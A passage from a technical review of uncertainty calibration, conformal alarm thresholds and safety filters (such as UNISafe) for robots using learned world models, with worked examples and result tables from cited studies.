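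The second task was ordering perishable goods for a supermarket. Recalibration cut unmet demand from 5.4% to 2.8% of units shipped and raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2%. The total loss, which counted each unit of waste and unmet demand equally, fell 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793 units, although the paper's text gives 14%. If wasted goods had cost four times as much as missed sales, the recalibrated agent would have done worse than the original.

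The third test used three simulated control tasks and a variant of PETS, the ensemble planner by Chua and colleagues. On HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, the recalibrated version nearly matched the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. On the other two tasks, it did at least as well as the original version.

These results support using recalibration to speed up learning, but they are weak evidence about safety. None of the tests counted accidents, and the learning curves show the highest reward so far, which cannot fall even if a later policy fails badly. Some of the gains may also come from correcting biased predictions rather than from better uncertainty estimates. If 70% of outcomes fall below a model's median prediction, for example, the map R shifts the median down. On a cart-pole task, the recalibrated predictions were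 more accurate early in training. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that uncalibrated forecasts may work well if they rank the agent's actions correctly.

### When the policy moves on

A correction fitted to held-out data applies to new data of the same kind. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low under slight distortion, but it rose significantly as the distortion grew. Ensembles stayed better calibrated under strong distortion, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

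Recalibration can even make calibration worse under such a shift. Hekler and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer networks, which are underconfident on clean images, so recalibration raises their confidence. Distortion then lowers their accuracy more than their confidence. For a network called EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE above its uncorrected value by 0.018 at the second-highest distortion strength and by 0.034 at the highest. The brain-scan classifiers had the same problem without artificial distortion. They were 98–99% accurate on the images used to set the temperature, and the resulting confidence was too high for a harder test set.

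Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested 420 networks across eight tasks with natural shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner. For single networks, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, improved calibration on shifted images. Calibration on familiar images often got worse, probably because the texture pictures raise the fitted temperature and so lower confidence everywhere. For ensembles, the texture pictures often worsened calibration on shifted images too. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network and then averaging their predictions worked better. Networks pretrained on very large image collections were also better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

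These experiments all used classifiers, but a robot's data also shift whenever its policy changes. Malik and colleagues' loop partly deals with this by fitting a new map each round, but the map is always one policy behind, and the calibration set contains data from all earlier policies. If every round adds the same amount of data, the newest policy supplies only 5% of the calibration set in round 20.

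Planning can also break calibration without taking the robot anywhere new. The robot in the earlier example compares 100 equally good routes, with independent, normally distributed prediction errors. Its 90% intervals may be perfectly calibrated over all 100 routes, but it picks the route whose return it overestimates most. The interval for that route contains the true return only if none of the 100 predictions is too high by more than 1.64 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

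### From one step to a whole rollout

Quantile recalibration usually corrects predictions one step ahead, but planning depends on predictions over many steps. Suppose a model's one-step position errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm, exactly as the model states. If the errors at different steps are independent, the standard deviation after ten steps is 3.2 cm. But if a worn wheel causes an error that is constant within each run and varies only between runs, the standard deviation after ten steps is 10 cm. The one-step errors have the same distribution in both cases, so any one-step recalibration would make the same correction in both. If the planner assumes independence, its 90% intervals after ten steps contain only about 40% of the outcomes in the second case.

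Shahid and Fleming (2025) compared their method, HopCast, with three ways of passing an ensemble's uncertainty from step to step. They measured calibration over long rollouts on five simulated systems, including a predator-prey model. HopCast predicts with a single network, then looks up the errors that network made in earlier rollouts with a similar starting point, current state and step number. It uses the average of these errors to correct the prediction and their spread to set the interval.

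In the table, the calibration error is the sum of squared differences between stated and observed frequencies at nine levels from 10% to 90%. The typical gap expresses the same result in percentage points. The last column is the reward on HalfCheetah when a PETS-style planner uses each method.

| Method | Calibration error | Typical gap | HalfCheetah reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopCast | 0.046 | 7 points | 7,170 |
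| Trajectory sampling, as in PETS | 0.075 | 9 points | 7,100 |
| Passing on only the average prediction | 0.21 | 15 points | 5,700 |
| Merging all predictions into one normal distribution at each step | 0.68 | 27 points | 200 |

The methods with poor calibration also earned less reward, but HopCast earned barely more than trajectory sampling despite its better calibration. On the three other control tasks, their rewards differed by at most two points. The evidence is indirect because Shahid and Fleming measured calibration on the five simulated systems, not on HalfCheetah, and took the ensembles' rewards from Chua and colleagues.

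Adding members to an ensemble widened its intervals only up to a point, so an ensemble can stay overconfident no matter how many members it has. HopCast's intervals are calibrated only for rollouts no longer than those in its training data.

### Calibrating the decision

Recalibration can also miss opposite errors in different places, as with the 90% intervals that were too wide on open floor and much too narrow in doorways. Their overall coverage was exactly 90%, so a correction based on that figure would leave every interval unchanged.

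Safety proofs often need much more than uncertainty estimates that are correct on average. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes, as Vignola and colleagues do, that the real dynamics stay within β standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. It notes that neural networks' one-step predictions can be recalibrated, but the kind of recalibration described here would not establish that assumption, because it can leave the doorway intervals much too narrow.

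One response is to require calibration only for the event on which a decision depends. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) defines threshold calibration for financial forecasts. For the robot, it would require

P(contact | stated probability of contact = p) = p for every p

Calibration requires that 5% of the actions with a stated risk of 5% lead to contact. A calibrated risk is closer to what a safety filter needs than an interval for the robot's position. Suppose an unnecessary stop has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of 20, so stopping is better when the risk is above about 5%. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) explains, using the example of whether to carry an umbrella, that if the probabilities are calibrated, a cut-off calculated from the losses in this way also gives the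 best actual result of all cut-offs. The argument assumes that the losses are the same every time, so it fails if some collisions are with chairs and others with people, unless the forecasts are calibrated separately for each kind of collision.

Decision calibration is an even weaker requirement. The forecasts need only be right on average across the cases where they lead the robot to stop, and separately across the cases where they lead it to continue. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that if this holds, no other way of using the forecasts has a better worst case than acting as if they were correct. If the forecasts don't meet even this requirement, the designer can move the cut-off. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) derives how far to move it when only an upper limit on the calibration error is known. The designer can also use a conformal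 threshold, which is set directly from held-out examples.

A model's forecasts can satisfy both threshold and decision calibration and still understate the risk in a particular place. Suppose a model's stated risk of contact is 2% everywhere, but the true risk is 1% on open floor and 11% in doorways, and nine in ten predictions are for open floor. The average true risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%, matching the stated risk, so the forecasts pass both tests. A filter with a 5% cut-off would still accept every doorway action, although the true risk there is more than twice the limit.

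### One map cannot change the ranking

If a model's uncertainty is lowest where its errors are most dangerous, applying a single map to all its predictions won't change that. Suppose a robot makes the same number of predictions on a rug, on open floor and in a doorway. Its standard deviations are correct on the rug and the open floor but five times too small in the doorway. Levi and colleagues' method then multiplies every standard deviation by √((1 + 1 + 25)/3) = 3.

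| Place | Actual error (standard deviation) | Stated σ | σ after recalibration | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar rug on an empty floor | 10 cm | 10 cm | 30 cm | 1 |
| Open floor | 4 cm | 4 cm | 12 cm | 2 |
| Doorway where people appear | 10 cm | 2 cm | 6 cm | 3 |

After recalibration, the stated uncertainty on the rug and the open floor is three times what it should be, and in the doorway it is still too low. A filter that stops the robot when σ exceeds a cut-off will stop it in the doorway only if the cut-off is below 6 cm, and then it will also stop it on the rug and the open floor. Any increasing map from σ to a corrected σ has this problem. Quantile recalibration has it too when the predictions are normal distributions, because at any given confidence level it multiplies σ by the same number everywhere.

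Recalibration can still change decisions that combine the uncertainty with a prediction. Suppose the robot can pass a chair with a predicted clearance of 0.30 m and σ = 0.14 m, or a table with a predicted clearance of 0.20 m and σ = 0.05 m. At β = 1.64, the worst-case clearances are 0.07 m and 0.12 m, so both routes are allowed. At β = 2.61, they are −0.07 m and 0.07 m, so only the route past the table is allowed. The larger β helps if the model is equally overconfident near both obstacles. If the model is overconfident only near the table, the larger β rules out the wrong route.

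Levi and colleagues show that predictions can be perfectly calibrated at every quantile level even when their stated uncertainties carry no information about the errors. In their example, the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and the model predicts a bell-shaped Cauchy distribution centered on zero. The width of each predicted distribution is the absolute value of a separate random number, also drawn from a standard normal distribution. Levi and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, in which the average squared error among all predictions with the same σ must equal σ². The doorway example fails this test because its predictions with σ = 2 cm have errors of 10 cm.

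A designer could apply a different correction for each value of σ. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) describes a similar method, in which a second model is trained to take the whole forecast as its input. This would work for the cases in the table, because only doorways have a stated σ of 2 cm. It would not work if a safe stretch of corridor had the same forecast as a doorway, because the second model could not tell them apart.

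The correction then needs information that the forecast leaves out. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) points out that existing calibration methods in robotics ignore the state, the action and the robot's observations. It uses camera images to adjust the uncertainty by location, which can help only if the images show what makes the dynamics hard to predict there.

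Wang and colleagues recommend comparing a model's uncertainty in harmless but unfamiliar states with its uncertainty just before a safety violation. This would reveal a wrong ranking here, where the uncertainty is 10 cm on the rug and 2 cm in the doorway, or 30 cm and 6 cm after recalibration.

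## How are alarm thresholds set, and what do they guarantee?

A filter that stops the robot when its model is too uncertain needs an uncertainty threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from held-out examples, so that a chosen error rate holds on average for new examples of the same kind. The designer's choice of examples determines whether the method limits false alarms or misses, and limiting one does not limit the other.

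### The right rank in a sorted list

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the theory of conformal prediction over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). It became popular because it needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

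Suppose a designer has 99 held-out examples of ordinary driving and wants at most 5% false alarms on such driving. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a score for each example, such as the ensemble disagreement.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where n is the number of examples and δ is the permitted error rate. Here the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.
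4. Raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeds the threshold.

This works because, if the new example is of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks in the combined list. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five highest, which has a probability of 5%. The argument depends only on ranks, so it holds even if the scores are poor estimates of the model's error.

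The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the 100 examples would be equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent examples from one source are exchangeable, but a set that mixes examples from before and after a change of policy generally isn't.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, derive the minimum number of examples, n, that the method needs. Because the rank must not exceed n, an error rate of δ requires n to be at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 19 examples for an error rate of 5%, 49 for 2% and 99 for 1%. With fewer examples, the only valid threshold is infinity, so the alarm never sounds.

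The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 examples the designer might have collected, so one particular set can give a threshold that is too low. By Lindemann and colleagues' formula, the true false alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points and a 1 in 40 chance of being above 10%. A more careful designer could use the largest of 59 scores as the threshold. The true rate is then above 5% only if all 59 scores lie in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

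Even with more data, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across situations, so most of the errors may still occur in doorways. *A Gentle Introduction* cites proofs that no method can guarantee the error rate in every individual situation without further assumptions about the data.

### One score per run

A robot that acts ten times a second records 6,000 steps in ten minutes, but those steps are not exchangeable. When the robot drives onto a rug, for example, its uncertainty may stay high for the next twenty steps. If it crossed no rug in those ten minutes, the 6,000 uncertainty scores contain almost no information about rugs.

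The usual approach is to calibrate the threshold on whole trajectories, or runs. If the robot starts each run independently under the same conditions and follows the same policy, the runs are exchangeable even though the steps within them are not. The obvious score for each run is its highest uncertainty at any step. With 99 calibration runs, setting the threshold at the 95th smallest score gives a new run at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding it.

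Seo and colleagues found this version too strict for their safety filter, UNISafe, because a single noisy estimate can determine a whole run's score and raise the threshold until the filter accepts unfamiliar steps. They instead score each run by the 95th percentile of its uncertainties, so the highest 5% of steps don't affect the score. This weakens the guarantee. With a probability of at least 95%, at most 5% of the steps in a new run exceed the threshold, which still allows five false alarms in a run of 100 steps.

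Calibrating on runs also leaves far fewer examples. Seo and colleagues had 500 runs for a simulated car, 100 for a simulated robot arm and 30 for a real arm. For the real arm, they relaxed both levels from 5% to 10%, so the threshold was the 28th smallest of the 30 scores. With so few runs, there is about a 4% chance that more than 20% of new runs score above the threshold, when the intended share was at most 10%.

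### Limiting false alarms or limiting misses

Seo and colleagues calibrated on familiar data because a dataset cannot contain examples of what is missing from it. Their guarantee limits how often the filter flags a familiar step as unfamiliar, but not how often it accepts an unfamiliar or dangerous step.

To limit misses, the designer has to calibrate on recorded hazards. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for warning systems in driving and robotic grasping. If a higher score means more danger, the designer sorts the scores of n recorded hazards from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score with rank δ(n + 1), rounded down. The filter refuses every action that scores at or above the threshold. A new hazard is equally likely to take any rank, so it falls below the threshold with a probability of at most δ.

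For a miss rate of 2%, this takes at least 49 recorded hazards. With exactly 49, the rank is 1, so the filter refuses anything that looks at least as dangerous as the least dangerous-looking hazard on record. With 48, the rank rounds down to zero and the filter has to refuse everything.

The two guarantees limit different errors, and both hold even if the score is pure noise. A noise score calibrated on familiar data at the 5% level raises an alarm 5% of the time, whether or not there is a hazard, so it misses 95% of hazards. Calibrating it on hazards at the same level limits misses to 5%, but it then flags 95% of safe actions. Luo and colleagues tested the second case by replacing their grasping score with random numbers. Misses stayed within the limit, and the false alarm rate was between 90% and 95%. With the real score, the false alarm rate was 11% at a 5% miss rate and 4% at a 10% miss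 rate.

Having too few recorded hazards can also cause many false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning system uses only the new score's rank among the scores of n recorded hazards, and guarantees a miss rate of at most δ for any distribution, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (n + 1)δ. With 24 recorded hazards and a 2% miss rate, at least half of all safe situations would trigger an alarm.

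Luo and colleagues' driving results show that the method can work with little data if the score is good. A situation counted as dangerous if another road user came too close, and the score was the distance that an existing model predicted. They took one trajectory from each recorded scene to keep the examples exchangeable. With 50 to 70 dangerous examples from one dataset, they kept misses within the limit and false alarms well below 1%.

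The limit applies to each hazard separately, and misses may still coincide. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet, whose vehicles could all fail together.

### The price of a low miss rate

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applied the method to a filter that reads a world model's latent state. A planner steers a simulated ball through a maze, and the ball brakes whenever the filter rejects an action. An action is a hazard if the ball touches a wall or a block during the action or the braking that follows. The study used one hazard from each of 598 recorded runs. For a miss rate of 2%, the rank is 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, rounded down to 11, so the study used the 11th smallest score as the threshold.

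The table shows the share of safe actions that the filter refused at different permitted miss rates.

| Permitted miss rate | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused | 66.8% | 40.2% | 30.2% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The filter missed far more of the hazards that the block caused than of the others, which these averages don't show. The recorded actions were also random, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the limit to actions that a planner proposes for future work.

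A miss rate of 2% per hazardous action can mean a much higher rate per run. If a policy proposes ten hazardous actions in one run and the misses are independent, the filter has an 18% chance of accepting at least one. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by calibrating on one state from each unsafe run. A person watches the robot and stops the run when it becomes unsafe, and the last state goes into the calibration set. A new unsafe run can pass without any alarm only if its last state raises none, so the miss rate for whole runs is at most δ.

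One warning system raises an alarm when the current state resembles the recorded unsafe states more than the safe ones. A test with a simulated drone used 25 unsafe runs and a permitted miss rate of 20%. The drone's original policy crashed in 52% of its demonstration runs, so the chance of a crash without warning was guaranteed to be at most 0.2 × 52%, or about 10%. None of the 50 test runs with the warning system ended in a collision.

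The proof counts an alarm in the last state of a run as a success, although by then it may be too late to brake. Feldman and colleagues therefore let the person stop a run early or mark a state several steps before the failure as the unsafe one.

### Finding the point of no return

UNISafe addresses late alarms with reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which the robot can no longer avoid a failure. Suppose the wheeled robot is driving towards a chair in a narrow corridor and needs 0.5 m to stop. At a distance of 0.3 m it has not touched anything, but a collision is already certain, so the filter has to intervene while the robot is still at least 0.5 m away.

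The analysis works as follows:

1. Give every state z a safety margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure. UNISafe trains a classifier on labelled recordings to compute this margin from the latent state.
2. Compute the safety value V(z), the lowest margin on the way ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on.
3. Use V as a monitor. If V is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a failure.
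4. Use the action that leads to the next state with the highest V as the fallback.

The safety value satisfies the equation

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

where z′ is the state that follows action a. In the corridor, with the clearance as the margin, V is 0.3 m when the robot is 0.8 m from the chair, because immediate braking leaves that much space. V depends on the worst moment of a run and not on a sum, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for a collision.

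With a few state variables, a computer can solve this equation on a grid. The latent states for UNISafe's robot arms have 1,536 components, too many for a grid, so Seo and colleagues instead learn V and the fallback policy by reinforcement learning, using rollouts of up to 30 steps in the world model. They slightly change the equation by adding a discount factor, which makes the learning converge.

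If the world model is wrong, these values are wrong too. When the model predicted that a car entering a forbidden area would jump to a safe place, the analysis would have given that manoeuvre a high safety value. Seo and colleagues therefore attach the uncertainty u, the Jensen–Rényi divergence among their small networks, to the latent state and replace the margin with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(τ − u) }

Here τ is the conformal threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. Any transition with u above τ now has a negative margin, like a collision. As a result, V is negative in states from which the robot cannot avoid an unfamiliar transition, and the fallback policy learns to turn the robot back before it reaches those states.

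While the robot runs, UNISafe checks each action the policy proposes. It allows the action if the action's uncertainty is at most τ and the safety value afterward is above a small positive number. Otherwise, the robot takes the fallback action. If the fallback is also too uncertain, the robot halts and waits for a person, which is reasonable for a tabletop arm but not for a drone in flight.

### How UNISafe performed

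Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a Dubins car, a simple simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer left, right or straight ahead. The training data consisted of 1,000 safe runs that never entered the forbidden areas, so the filter could recognise those areas only as unfamiliar. Because the car's true dynamics are known, the researchers could compute the correct safety value for every state and compare it with the filter's estimate. They also raised and lowered the threshold by 0.3. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two middle columns.

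| Threshold | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states refused | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% | 0.94 |
| Raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% | 0.71 |
| Lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% | 0.90 |

Raising the threshold increased the miss rate, the share of unsafe states that the filter accepted, from 5% to 57%, while lowering it mainly caused more false alarms. The miss rate was as low as 5% because, in this task, the networks disagreed strongly just outside the data and everything outside the data was forbidden; calibration on familiar data did not guarantee it.

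In another test the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the training data contained 1,000 expert runs around it and 50 random ones. Balanced accuracy was 0.94 with the uncertainty term and 0.84 without it. From 181 difficult starting points, with the car heading for the obstacle, it stayed safe 82% of the time with the term and 63% without. Over all safe starting points it stayed safe 97% of the time with the term and 98% without, so the term made no difference in easy cases. With 500 or more random runs in the data, the term stopped helping and both versions scored 0.97, because the data contained enough failures for the world model to learn from.

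In this test, the car was safe beyond the edge of the map, but its model was highly uncertain there. To keep the filter from treating this area as a failure, Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty term there. A robot that meets an unfamiliar but harmless rug has no such information to show that the rug is safe.

In the next, harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The researchers trained the world model on 3,000 safe and unsafe runs and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

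| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without the uncertainty term | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The uncertainty term cut failures by a third, from 30% to 20%, but most of the runs that no longer failed ended unfinished. The last row uses the variance among networks that output no noise estimate, so it does not separate noise from missing knowledge. This version failed slightly less often, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and it left 28% of the tasks unfinished, compared with 8%. Which version is better depends on how much worse a fallen block is than an unfinished task.

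The uncertainty term mattered more when the arm followed a policy trained to imitate 200 safe runs. That policy failed 44% of the time on its own and 51% of the time with the filter that lacked the term, so a filter that relies too much on its world model can increase failures. With UNISafe, the policy failed 15% of the time, though 28% of the runs were unfinished.

Seo and colleagues also compared the filter with an uncertainty penalty. A policy trained on recorded data with a penalty weight of 0.5 failed in 63% of runs on the block task. Adding UNISafe to the same policy reduced failures to 26%, with 33% of runs unfinished. They report only this weight, so a larger penalty might have worked better.

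Finally, they tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where the player pulls a block out of a tower and places it on top. The world model learned from 720 runs, of which 90 were failures. The researchers then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays when UNISafe checked each action, and in 82% with the filter that lacked the uncertainty term, even though they had made that filter stricter to keep the comparison fair. The gap is too large to be chance. But all 50 sequences should have been stopped, so this test could not measure false alarms. In a separate demonstration, a person steering the arm could still tilt and pull blocks freely, which suggests that there were not many false alarms.

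### What lies outside the guarantee

Seo and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the whole system. The safety value and the fallback policy come from reinforcement learning and can be wrong even if the threshold is right. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. In the block task, the arm failed in 20% of the runs even though the threshold was calibrated at the 5% level.

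Even the component's guarantee holds only for runs like those in the calibration set. The filter changes the runs, because each time it replaces an action, the robot ends up somewhere the original policy might not have gone. The fallback policy adds a further bias. It learns to prefer actions with low estimated uncertainty, so it will tend to choose those whose uncertainty the networks underestimate. Some newer filters adjust while the robot runs, but the one in *When World Models Lie* (2026) reacts only after prediction errors appear and has no formal safety guarantee.

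A prediction can be wrong even when its uncertainty score is low. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model can be imprecise or biased on transitions that count as familiar. For example, the approach to the cabinet with a person behind it counts as familiar, so any threshold that would stop the robot there would also keep it from driving at all.

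## Does disagreement between models track their errors?

Uncertainty penalties, constraints and alarm thresholds rely on uncertainty being higher where the model's predictions are worse. In simulated tasks it usually is, but the relationship can weaken when a policy exploits the model, which is when it matters most for a safety filter. The tests below measure only prediction errors, which may or may not be dangerous.

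### Six measures and two tests

Lu and colleagues compared six uncertainty measures on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. A simulator can compute the true next state for any state and action, so the researchers could measure the model's error at every step.

Four of the measures are the largest predicted variance, the largest pairwise difference, the ensemble standard deviation and the ensemble variance. The other two use likelihoods. The log-likelihood variance measures how much the ensemble members differ in the log-probability they give to a next state sampled from one of them. The leave-one-out divergence measures how far one random member's predicted distribution is from the combined distribution of the others.

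One test trained the ensemble on one policy's recordings and measured its errors on recordings from other policies, ranging from random to expert. The other test recreated model exploitation:

1. Train policies inside the learned model without any uncertainty penalty.
2. Select the five policies whose return the model overestimates most.
3. Run them in the model and record each uncertainty measure at every step.
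4. Load each state and action from these rollouts into the simulator, and compare the true next state with the predicted one.

The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the true error. The correlation is 1 if both rank all steps in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
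|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

On HalfCheetah, the four better measures were much less reliable for policies that exploit the model. This would happen if training steers policies towards errors that these measures miss. But reliability did not drop on Hopper, so exploitation does not always have this effect. The two likelihood measures mostly did poorly, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the measures' sensitivity to the exact distributions that the ensemble members predict.

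The largest predicted variance does almost as well as the largest pairwise difference, although it does not measure disagreement. This is probably because these simulators are deterministic. With no noise to predict, each network learns to output a variance that matches the typical size of its own errors. On a real floor, the variance would also reflect wheel slip, so it would probably be a poorer guide to model error. Adding ensemble members did not reliably help, because the best number varied with the robot, the data and the measure.

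### What a correlation of 0.6 means

Linear correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, whereas rank correlation uses only their order. Suppose five steps have errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cm and uncertainties of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The rank correlation is 1, but the linear correlation is 0.76. Lu and colleagues prefer rank correlation because outliers and stretched scales affect it less.

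An alarm threshold also depends only on the order of the uncertainty estimates, so rank correlation is more relevant for a safety filter. An uncertainty penalty depends on their sizes as well, and the ensemble standard deviation did worse on linear correlation with the error, which was between 0.52 and 0.64 in the four tests.

Suppose a robot brakes at the 10% of steps with the highest uncertainty, and that uncertainty and error are related like two correlated normal variables. At a rank correlation of 0.82, the robot would fail to brake for about 6% of the worst 1% of errors, compared with about 31% at 0.61.

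Uncertainty can correlate strongly with error and still be low where the error matters most. For example, if uncertainty ranks 99 of 100 steps perfectly by error but is lowest at the step with the largest error, the rank correlation is still 0.94.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well each measure detects the worst errors of exploiting policies, averaged over both robots. For the largest 1% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUC of 0.93, so a random step from this group had higher uncertainty than a random other step 93% of the time. But the average precision, the share of correct alarms averaged over stricter and looser thresholds, was only 0.25. The measure is informative, since chance would give about 0.01, although on average three in four alarms were false. Ordinary steps outnumber the worst ones 99 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

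### Unfamiliar states and wrong predictions

A model can be accurate on a state that is unlike its training data. Lu and colleagues measured the distance from each state and action to the nearest recorded example, and tested whether uncertainty could detect the most distant steps. The ensemble standard deviation detected the most distant 10% of steps with an AUC of 0.79, and the 10% with the largest prediction errors with an AUC of 0.90. For the top 1%, the AUCs were closer, at 0.90 and 0.93.

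In one Hopper rollout, the model made a large error close to its training data and later made accurate predictions far from it. Errors often came in short spikes, after which the rollout could return to states the model predicted well. This suggests that stopping a rollout at its first uncertain step, as MOReL does, may discard useful predictions.

Agreement between a model's members in an unfamiliar situation is helpful if their prediction is correct. For example, if a robot drives onto an unfamiliar rug that behaves like the rest of the floor, and the model correctly predicts its motion, the filter doesn't need to stop it. But agreement is a problem for filters that use disagreement to detect unfamiliar situations. Neural networks can give very different inputs similar internal representations, so the members may also all predict the same motion as on ordinary floor when the rug behaves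 differently.

### Getting the sizes right

An ensemble can rank its errors well and still misestimate how large they are. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) compared an ensemble with a single autoregressive model on Hopper. An autoregressive model predicts the parts of the next state one at a time, using each predicted part as an input for the next. It can therefore learn how the robot's joints move together, which a model that predicts all parts independently would miss.

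On recordings from a medium-quality policy, the largest gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.056 for the autoregressive model, 0.117 for a single ordinary network and 0.233 for the ensemble. The ensemble was underconfident. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member's variance already matched its typical error, so adding the disagreement between members made the total variance too large. In a safety filter with a fixed margin of βσ, an inflated σ would cause false alarms rather than misses.

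In longer rollouts, the autoregressive model lost this advantage. After ten steps, the ensemble was better calibrated on three of the four datasets. On data from a random policy, the autoregressive model explained 50% of the variation in the true states, while the ensemble explained 94%.

Policies trained with the autoregressive model still earned much higher returns on three of the four datasets. On the medium-quality data, they scored 67 instead of 14, where 100 is expert performance. Benechehab and colleagues conclude that calibration one step ahead matters most for this kind of training, but they used one simulated robot and three repetitions. With better settings, Lu and colleagues' ensembles scored higher than this autoregressive model on three of the four types of Hopper data, but on an older version of the datasets.

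### Larger world models

Current world models can predict whole video frames and may take too much compute to train several times. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for warning signals inside a single 350-million-parameter model trained on 200 simulated tasks. They use "hallucination" to mean a rollout that looks plausible but departs from the true dynamics.

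Hansen and Wang tested three signals. The re-encoding error is how much a predicted latent state changes when the model turns it into an image and back again. The other two signals depend on how the model makes a prediction: it starts from random noise and refines it in several steps. Flow instability is how much the prediction still changes during the later steps, and the variance between seeds is how much the prediction differs when the model starts from different noise. They divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because more motion raises all three.

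On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, so higher signals went with worse predictions. The table shows AUCs for two kinds of failure: predictions that barely respond to the robot's actions, and rollouts no more accurate than repeating the last real frame.

| Signal | Action ignored | Rollout diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
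| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance between seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion in the scene | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance from the nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |

Distance from the data again predicted error less well than the model's own signals. But the amount of motion alone predicted divergence almost as well as the signals did. This may be due to how the test defines failure. Repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves, and dividing a signal by the amount of motion makes it large in those same scenes. The signals have a clearer advantage in predicting ignored actions.

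The AUCs also compare whole tasks. They show that the signals can identify tasks the model handles badly, but not whether they can identify the moment when a robot should brake. Variance between seeds also differs from ensemble disagreement. Every seed uses the same weights, so an error in those weights can appear in all the predictions. A model that has correctly learned that an outcome is random would also give different predictions for different seeds.

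Hansen and Wang then used the re-encoding error to choose which data to collect in ten new tasks, with 50 runs per task. After further training on this data, a planner using the model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.276 without new data, 0.228 with data from random actions and 0.362 with data from human play. This suggests that the signal finds errors that more data can fix. However, the predicted rollouts were only slightly better than after training on random data, and each score comes from only three episodes per task. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings hold for real robots with noisy sensors and partial observability.

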